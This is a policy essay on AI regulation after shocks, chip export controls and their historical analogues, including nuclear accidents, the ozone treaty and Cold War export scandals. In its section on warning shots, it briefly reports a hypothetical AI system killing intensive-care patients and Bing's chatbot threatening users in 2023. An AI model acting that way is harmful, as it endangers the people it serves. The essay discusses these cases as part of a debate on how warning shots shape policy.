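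Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and seven months after Pew found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. But people who want AI to slow down may not want a ban, especially one that might cover products already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes that objection in its title. It also reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. Democratic control makes a hearing more likely, but Trump could veto either bill.

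### How a new issue becomes partisan

A bill's chances also depend on whether the parties have taken sides. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how parties began to do so in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 responses from 44 states. They also traced four enacted measures through hearings and votes: an Idaho law on software that assesses defendants before trial, Illinois's rules on AI in hiring, and Colorado's laws on insurance pricing and facial recognition.

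In the survey, 65 per cent of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate it, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans supporting formal government regulation.

The case studies suggest that whether a bill sets off a partisan fight can depend on how sponsors define the problem, what tool they choose, who testifies, and which established policy field the bill falls into. Idaho's sponsors first presented their bill as a remedy for racial bias and met resistance. They dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the transparency requirement, and won unanimous support. Illinois's 2019 law, which required employers to tell applicants about AI and get their consent, passed with support from both parties, but two years later some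 Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups over insurance pricing, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition, and some Republicans supported the limits.

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately choosing a favourable field. They warn that early agreement may be shallow, since Republicans may accept a mild rule to avoid a strong one while Democrats see it as a first step. The study had a response rate of about 2 per cent and its cases include only successful bills, so it is better evidence of how partisanship can start than of how common it is.

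Its argument fits the politics of compute well. Annenberg found Republicans much less likely than Democrats to say the government had done too little on AI, yet Republicans were more likely to support the MATCH Act, by 77 per cent to 59 per cent, according to the AI Policy Institute (2026). The chip bills restrict an industry as firmly as most AI safety proposals would, but their sponsors presented them as national security measures and put them in the defence bill. Republicans were also more likely to think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, by 54 per cent to 34 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

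Voters do not yet divide neatly by party over data centres, but they may come to. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026) reported that opposition to data centres had led Trump to defend the industry by August. Democrats gained most from the issue in November. Party cues can change attitudes quickly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes such a change in views of the government's ability to regulate AI, and the obvious explanation is that a Republican now runs the government.

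### Date, limits or cover?

Public opinion probably affects the timing of local rules on data centres. Support for data centres collapsed within about a year, moratoria followed, and Shapiro changed course in the middle of a campaign. But the number of proposals was also growing. In New York, data centres requesting more than 8 gigawatts in total joined the queue for grid connections in 2025, so officials may have been responding to the applications themselves. Comparing states with similar numbers of proposals would help separate the two explanations. If opinion determines the timing, the states where opposition grew first should have acted first.

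On chip exports, public opinion seems mainly to help politicians justify measures they have already chosen. Officials wrote the 2022 controls before most people had a view, and the 2026 bills existed before the AI Policy Institute polled on them. Senators could still cite the institute's results when they moved the bills into the defence package a month later. Internal drafts and memos could test this explanation by showing whether sponsors settled on a measure before they saw any polling and used the polls only to sell it. Evidence that they dropped a measure because it polled badly, while the lobbying and the intelligence stayed the same, would suggest instead that opinion limited their options. So far it seems to limit them only loosely, since voters favour both chip controls and a deal with China.

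The new governors of Georgia and Maine offer a clearer test because they called for pauses as candidates and will soon have the power to impose them. If they do so in 2027, while governors who had not called for pauses leave similar projects alone, that will be strong evidence that the election affected the timing.

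## What do earlier technologies show about regulating after a shock?

Since 1979, some accidents and scandals have led governments to adopt binding rules within months, while others of similar severity have led only to advice. Nuclear power, ozone protection and export control provide examples of both. The outcome depended much less on severity than on whether the harm reached other countries, whether someone had a proposal ready, and whether the governments involved were willing to accept binding rules.

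### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after its operators worsened a cooling fault. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reformed operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and shared the results among its members.

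Other governments sent observers or reviewed their own plants, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The accident had harmed no other country, and American regulators could correct American failings on their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent the next few years preparing for a worse accident. It launched a programme of voluntary safety reviews in 1982, and by early 1985 it had also published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents that might affect neighbouring countries.

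Those guidelines gave negotiators a starting point after a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Fallout spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

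Governments agreed so quickly partly because the convention requires little of them. A state must report an accident if the radiation could cross a border and affect another country's safety, but the convention sets no rules for building or running reactors. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994.

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 is the only accident besides Chernobyl rated at the top level of the international nuclear event scale. The IAEA had more experience by then, but its members adopted only a non-binding action plan that September. Some governments wanted compulsory international inspections and others refused them. Most of the contamination fell on Japan or the Pacific, so neighbouring countries had less reason to insist. Governments acted more firmly at home. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close its reactors.

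### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for years, but the UN Environment Programme kept negotiations going, and in March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

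Much of the preparation was complete when scientists discovered the ozone hole. Diplomats already had a forum and a framework they could add limits to. Political support came later. DuPont, a leading CFC producer that expected to sell substitutes, supported international limits only in September 1986, and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, backed a strong treaty. The Montreal Protocol let governments begin with modest cuts and tighten them later, so they did not have to settle every dispute in 1987.

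Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They had a well-developed theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and the hole itself was alarming. But the research flights that tied the hole to CFCs were still measuring chlorine over Antarctica at the signing, and their results came out afterwards.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris called CoCom. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg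 case* (2014) explains that CoCom banned sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine's had nine, so the company told the Japanese government they were a simpler model.

Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. An employee of the trading company that arranged it may have informed CoCom, or the Pentagon may have noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The scandal broke in 1987, years after the Soviet Union had installed the machines.

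Japan and Norway responded within months. In a statement of 18 September 1987, the White House welcomed Japan's heavier criminal penalties and stricter licensing, and said Norway would introduce a new export control law that month (Reagan Library, 1987). The National Academies describe the 1987 amendments as the most significant of more than twenty that Japan had made to its export law since 1949.

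Fear of American sanctions probably hurried both governments. Members of Congress had proposed several bills to punish the two companies. The Reagan administration opposed the bills because it blamed weak national controls more than individual firms. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, a January 1988 news report, says officials hoped that tougher CoCom enforcement would dissuade Congress from passing them, but Congress imposed sanctions later that year.

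The companies' guilt was much clearer than the damage they had done, which estimates put at between $1 billion and $100 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, a Norwegian inquiry found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union, a total of 140 in the decade before the scandal.

People also drew opposite lessons from that case. Representative Don Bonker wrote in Multinational Monitor (1987) that it showed governments should control fewer goods and enforce the controls better. He complained that opponents were citing it to argue for broader controls. In January 1988, CoCom decided to tighten enforcement and shorten its list, which was close to what Bonker wanted.

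### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

A decade later a similar scandal led Congress to restrict computer exports. In 1995 President Clinton had relaxed the controls on supercomputers and sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell machines rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to China, Russia, India and other third-tier countries without a licence if they judged the buyer to be civilian. Diamond reported in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that critics objected that computer companies lacked the intelligence information to make that judgement.

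On 13 January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced at a press conference that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers. Diamond's *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1997) reports that they were for simulating nuclear explosions. Officials rarely learn of a diversion from the buyer, and Mikhailov's announcement left little room to dispute where the machines had gone.

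In April, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control asked a House subcommittee to require a licence for every machine above 2,000 MTOPS sold to the third tier, according to its *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. The House added a version of this requirement to the defence bill on 19 June by 332 votes to 88. The Senate rejected a similar amendment and voted 72 to 17 to study the matter instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called the House measure "an outrageous, regressive policy", and Vice President Al Gore and other officials lobbied against it.

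House and Senate negotiators agreed on a compromise that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before each sale. Any of five departments and agencies could then force the exporter to apply for a licence by objecting within ten days. Commerce also had to check where each machine was and how the buyer was using it. Clinton signed the bill on 18 November despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

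Three weeks before President Clinton signed the 1997 law tightening controls on computer exports, the New York Times reported that 16 IBM supercomputers had gone to Russia's Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory after Washington refused a licence (*Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997). The report may have made a veto harder, but the House had passed its measure four months earlier. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) wrongly presents the law as partly a response to the Cox Committee's report on technology transfers to China. The House did not create that committee until 1998.

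The computer industry and the White House were on the same side in both 1997 and 2025. They defeated the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but won only a compromise in 1997. Their opponents in 1997 could point to particular American machines in a nuclear weapons laboratory, whereas GAIN's supporters mostly argued about chip shortages and future risks.

### How the computer limits rose again

Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch had predicted that the "absurdity" of the 1997 provision would soon become obvious because computers were improving so quickly. An ordinary desktop in 1997 was about as powerful as machines that counted as supercomputers in 1991. By 1999, as Jones noted, a single Pentium III processor rated 1,300 MTOPS, so a workstation with two exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit.

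The table gives the level above which civilian buyers in third-tier countries needed a licence, using McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. Clinton (1999) said in his *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* that business computers that foreign companies could also make would soon exceed the old limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) added that buyers could link many personal computers to get the same performance. The 2002 increase reportedly accommodated servers built with Intel's new Itanium chip.

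The 1997 law slowed these changes but did not stop them. The president had to send Congress a justification and then wait 180 days before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice. Clinton complained about the delay, and in 2000 the Senate voted 86 to 11 to cut it to 60 days, according to HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000). The Information Technology Industry Council, which campaigned against the chip bills in 2026, supported the cut. The shorter period became law that October, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

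By 2006 officials had abandoned MTOPS as their measure of computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that it overrated cheap processors and underrated the specialised vector machines that mattered more for weapons work. The new measure counted 64-bit calculations, in trillions per second, and multiplied the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75, which an ordinary machine reached at 2.5 trillion calculations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. Officials chose that level partly because China had already built powerful clusters from ordinary parts.

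The law required the president to explain what military uses a higher limit would permit and how they would affect national security. Two months after the new limit took effect, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress had not fully done so. When BIS raised the limit again in 2016, the president still had to report to Congress first, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The procedure that Congress adopted after the Russian purchases had by then lasted nearly two decades, compared with less than three years for the original performance limit.

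### Five conditions for a shock to produce an agreement

Researchers who study AI warning shots have proposed five conditions that make a shock more likely to lead to an international agreement: people can tell what caused the event, the harm crosses borders, an existing institution can bring governments together, a workable solution is ready, and the governments whose consent matters have political reasons to agree. The table applies these conditions to the six cases, including two that led to national laws.

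| Shock | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Existing institution | Ready solution | Aligned politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | National regulator, IAEA | No, an inquiry followed | At home only | Domestic reform, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Incomplete | Yes | UN Environment Programme | Framework convention, substitutes on the way | Not at first, yes by 1987 | Binding protocol after 28 months |
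| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | IAEA | IAEA guidelines | Yes | Two conventions after 5 months |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg, 1987 | Yes | Yes, extent disputed | CoCom | Heavier penalties, stricter licensing | Yes, under US pressure | Stricter national laws within months |
| Computers in Russia, 1997 | Yes | A risk, no proven harm | Congress | Wisconsin Project's proposal | Divided | US law after 10 months |
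| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Limited | IAEA | Proposals for inspections | No | Non-binding plan after 6 months |

Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in causing harm across borders. The ozone case suggests that governments can act before they have settled the cause. An institution already existed in all six cases, so the table cannot show how much harder agreement would be without one. This gap is serious for AI because the 2026 incidents affected organisations in more than one country, but no counterpart to the IAEA was ready to draft a treaty.

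"Aligned politics" fits the results well, but partly because governments that adopt a treaty have, by definition, found reasons to agree. The condition would be more useful if observers judged it before the shock, for instance by checking whether the main industry still opposed regulation. The ozone case would have looked unpromising by that test in May 1985, since DuPont did not support international limits until sixteen months later. Full agreement also matters less when one legislature can act alone. Supporters of the American computer law had to win a compromise in one defence bill, while supporters of inspections after Fukushima had to persuade sovereign states that could each refuse.

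Six hand-picked cases cannot firmly establish any of this. Most are famous because of what followed, and quieter events are easy to miss, such as the decade of European machine-tool sales that Norway uncovered. A different selection could also lead to different conclusions. COVID-19 caused harm in almost every country and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join. A better test would first list every accident or diversion above a certain severity, then check which ones led to rules.

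### Is a warning shot only an interpretation?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that a disaster would persuade people by itself. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals at first blame power cuts or a bad software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

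Will Aldred, commenting on the essay, quoted the writer Gwern's more radical objection that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot does little damage by definition, so a sceptic can cite it as proof that the danger is overblown. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny. The claim that warning shots convince people is circular if an event counts as a warning shot only when it convinces people.

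Birkland's definition of a focusing event avoids circularity because it describes the event without assuming its political effect. The older cases still support much of what Elmore says about interpretation. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, opened 12 days before Three Mile Island and gave Americans a frightening way to understand an accident that released little radiation. Prior beliefs can therefore lead people to overestimate a danger as well as overlook it. At Chernobyl, detectors in Sweden mattered more than anyone's beliefs because they exposed an accident that the Soviet government was concealing.

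One commenter, Jack S, replied that people can prepare for moments of unusual attention without hoping for disasters, by keeping proposals ready, building relationships with officials and not using up their credibility too early. Elmore agreed and saw no conflict with her essay. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea. She answered that she had never heard anyone in AI safety propose the stronger version, in which people educate the public first.

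The IAEA's guidelines and the Wisconsin Project's testimony show that such preparation can give governments both an explanation of the event and a text or number to adopt. But opponents can prepare too. After the Toshiba affair, both sides of the export control debate had an interpretation ready.

Another commenter thought accidents were useful mainly because they show engineers how systems fail, as air-crash investigations do. Engineers learned from Three Mile Island in this way, although it produced no treaty. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators formed a worldwide association modeled on the American industry's inspection institute. The association still reviews plants.

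## Does restricting chips early preserve an advantage or use it up?

A government that can cut a rival off from AI chips can do so while the rival has no substitute, or it can wait and use the possibility as a threat. The effects of acting early are hard to judge. A control looks weak in its first years because chips already installed keep working and buyers who expect the rule stock up before it takes effect. A long restriction also gives the rival more reason to make its own chips, which can make the control ineffective later.

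### A worked example

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of compute when one bans chip sales to the other. The country imposing the ban doubles its compute every year, while the target can add only 20 units a year. After one year they have 200 and 120 units, a ratio of 1.67. The ratio rises to 2.86 after two years (400 to 140) and 5 after three (800 to 160). Someone judging the ban after one year might conclude that it had failed, because the target would have 20 per cent more compute than before.

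The example assumes that chips never wear out, that a unit is equally useful in both countries, and that the first country grows just as fast without selling to the target. It also assumes that the target would have kept pace without a ban, keeping the ratio at 1. It measures only compute, and a fivefold lead in compute may produce a much smaller lead in what AI models can do.

The table shows how the ratio changes if the target finds other sources of chips.

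| Change to the example | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 2.86 | 5.00 | 16.00 |
| The target stockpiles 40 units just before the ban | 1.25 | 2.22 | 4.00 | 13.33 |
| Smugglers bring in 40 extra units every year | 1.25 | 1.82 | 2.86 | 8.00 |
| Domestic output starts at 20 units and triples every year | 1.67 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.27 |

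Stockpiling and smuggling look the same after a year, but the stockpile matters less and less over time, while smuggling keeps narrowing the gap. Domestic production that triples every year makes no difference at first, but by the sixth year the target has 7,380 units to its rival's 6,400. Few industries triple their output for that long, but an observer could not tell from the first year's figures whether this one would.

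### Stockpiling before a rule

The best-documented case of stockpiling involves high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Huawei's Ascend AI chips depended entirely on Korean memory. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published early in 2025, Western media had reported the planned restriction six months ahead, which gave Huawei ample time to stockpile. Rhodium thought the stock might be enough for Huawei to meet its 2025 production targets but would not solve its supply problem for long.

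Chinese companies tried something similar with rented chips. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026, citing three unnamed people, that they were rushing to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules. One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving overseas capacity, and smaller AI laboratories were considering it in South-East Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). BIS announced its remote-access rule on 16 November.

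Renting is a poor way to stockpile computing power, though, because the rule also applies to data centres that already serve large Chinese customers, whereas chips already in a Chinese warehouse stay there whatever BIS decides. A control on use therefore gives buyers less reason to hurry than a control on shipments does.

### Smuggled and rented chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit for adding up different chips.) Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It compiled alleged diversions worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied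 the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for smuggling is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share is detected. Its yearly estimates rose from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, so the steady 40 units a year in the example may make the ban look more effective than it is. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

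Renting probably added even more. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad in 2026 and could have rented 32 per cent by 2027. It adds that about two-thirds of the overseas rental demand goes to South-East Asia. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites an October report in the South China Morning Post that remote access gave China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Both forecasts assumed that renting would remain legal.

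ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. That would be about 14 per cent of the 20 million that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and also got about 2.8 million, although he called his method less precise and said both figures could be wrong. Both estimates roughly fit Epoch AI's work, which implies about 1.9 million inside China at the end of 2025, excluding rented chips.

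### Can China make its own?

Chinese factories can make AI chips, but so far they make few. SMIC's production line for Huawei's Ascend chips had raised its yield, the share of chips that work, from 20 to 40 per cent within a year, according to anonymous sources in a Financial Times report that Rhodium cited in early 2025. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with all American production. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total of 6.89 million.

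Whether that share grows depends largely on memory. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, even though Huawei plans much better chips. This suggests that the controls on memory and factory equipment are slowing the switch to domestic chips that the chip controls encourage.

The equipment controls left a gap in early 2025, when Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would take over the work and China would become independent sooner. Rhodium thought staying would also help China, since SMIC could use every month of foreign help to improve its process.

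Chinese developers have also found ways to need fewer chips. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that export restrictions pushed them to build more efficient models, partly by relaxing accuracy requirements to save time and money. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation saves the most compute when American models are far ahead, so it limits the advantage of a lead in compute.

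### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent "reasoning" model. R1 performed about as well as o1, and DeepSeek published its weights and charged roughly 4 per cent of OpenAI's price for access. Critics of the chip controls took this as proof that good engineering could make up for missing hardware, and that scarcity had driven DeepSeek to find shortcuts.

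Supporters of the controls pointed to the hardware DeepSeek already had. Estimates of its stock varied widely but included both H100s and H800s. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023, only fifteen months before R1 appeared. DeepSeek itself acknowledged that limited access to chips was a significant obstacle. Rhodium added that efficiency and compute complement each other, because American developers could copy DeepSeek's methods and apply them on far larger clusters.

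The second reading fits the dates better. R1 came out soon after BIS closed a large gap in the control, when the worked example suggests the control would have had little effect. The price comparison is also weak evidence about compute, because a company can charge less than its rivals for many reasons. But the controls did not stop DeepSeek's methods from spreading, since R1's release gave developers everywhere a working reasoning model and a description of how to train one.

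BIS officials predicted that the controls would start to constrain Chinese developers once data centres outside China had moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Rhodium expected to happen by 2026. This prediction is hard to test because Chinese developers could rent Blackwells abroad, and Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled into China in 2025. Even so, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked the compute to meet demand. This is evidence of a shortage of compute for serving customers, but it doesn't show that Moonshot was unable to train a good model.

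### The first effects of the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule closed one of those routes. Within days, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two unnamed sources in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Reuters then reported, also from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. This is Moonshot's own worst-case forecast, and the company has an interest in how Washington and Beijing see the rule.

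The rule's effect will be hard to isolate, as the same Reuters report shows (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The rule could now delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model with a new design that the company says matches models three to four times its size.

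Cloud contracts also changed quickly. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to a Liquid Compute index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) attributes the story to Bloomberg. Liquid Compute's chief executive said Asian data centres were "trying to broker [compute] into the US". If they succeed, the rule will widen the gap both by taking compute away from Chinese developers and by making it available to American ones.

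The price fall is only suggestive, because the index period began more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. The suspension would tend to push prices back up. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or up to 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. The number of licences BIS grants for those tenants will be a better measure of the rule's effect than a month of prices.

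### Deny the chips or keep the threat?

The case for acting early is that a ban does the most damage while the target has no alternative supply. In 2022 China depended entirely on foreign suppliers for the equipment to make advanced chips. Rasser and Wolf argued that it could not "will its way to autarky", since it had already fallen well short of the production targets it set in 2015 and lacked both skills and components. If China's dependence was going to decline anyway, each year of waiting would have made a US ban less effective.

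The case for waiting is that a threatened ban can influence a rival for as long as the rival fears it, but once the ban is imposed, the rival has little left to lose. Chinese companies also learn from a ban that American suppliers are unreliable, and foreign suppliers learn that they could win Chinese orders by removing American parts from their products. Rasser and Wolf conceded that this last danger was realistic and called the 2022 rule a calculated risk.

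However, a threat has to be believable to work, and a believable threat also makes the target prepare. China's 2015 targets show that it already wanted its own chip industry, and the restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 showed Beijing what Washington could do. So the 2022 controls probably made an existing effort more urgent. They also didn't use up all of Washington's leverage, since Washington later lifted restrictions in exchange for Chinese concessions.

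In 2026 the United States tried to restore Chinese dependence by loosening its rules. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 policy could let China buy nearly a million chips, more than twice its expected domestic output of comparable ones. Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales would help Chinese developers in the short term without slowing China's drive for self-reliance. They also warn that each new condition on sales may shorten the period of dependence that makes the controls effective. Waiting might have preserved more leverage before 2019, but loosening the rules now does not seem to restore it.

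### It depends on when AI becomes decisive

Whether to restrict chips early depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes economies or the balance of military power on a historic scale. In the earlier example, where the target's chip output triples every year, the country that imposed the ban is ahead for five years and behind from the sixth. The early ban was a good decision if transformative AI arrives in the third year, but it may have helped the target if transformative AI arrives in the tenth and the target would not have built its chip industry without the ban.

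The lag also means that a government can't wait until the last moment to restrict chips. A country that doubles its compute once a year can at most double its relative lead in the year after a ban, even if the target adds no compute. A government that starts level with the target and wants a fivefold lead therefore has to act more than two years ahead, and earlier still if the target has a stockpile of chips.

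Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, connects the American debate to this question. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect AI to take over much of the work of building better AI, perhaps within months, and to give the leader a decisive advantage, so they want to use the American lead in compute now. Jensen Huang and others expect more gradual progress, and think tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance for little gain.

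Rhodium compared two policies. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the United States would close off remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would raise the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies from 6 to 12 in 2027. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of this ratio for 2030.

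| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium's estimates allow a rough test of the main objection to strict enforcement, which is that controls spur Chinese industry. Suppose the objection is entirely right, so that China's chip industry succeeds under strict enforcement and struggles under the transactional policy. The ratio in 2030 would then be 5 under either policy, but strict enforcement would still have produced a larger American lead in 2027. So even someone who accepts the objection should prefer strict enforcement on this measure if they expect transformative AI by 2030. They should be less confident if they expect it in 2040, because a successful chip industry would put China in a much stronger position to catch up after 2030.

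Beijing could also answer strict enforcement by withholding rare earths. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation will help keep the Trump administration from committing fully to either policy, and it expects a muddled middle course in which China continues to pursue self-reliance. If the United States also polices smuggling and remote access poorly, it would give Chinese chipmakers most of the encouragement a strict ban provides but gain a much smaller lead.

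## Is it better to act before or after AI capabilities become alarming?

Governments considering limits on AI development itself also face the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late with fewer options. A third option is to prepare by building the means to restrain AI without using them yet. Preparation is cheap and looks best under a wide range of assumptions, but it works only if a warning arrives in time.

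### The dilemma, before AI and since

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of his argument: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

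*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Now the harms are clear, but change is difficult because so much else depends on the car.

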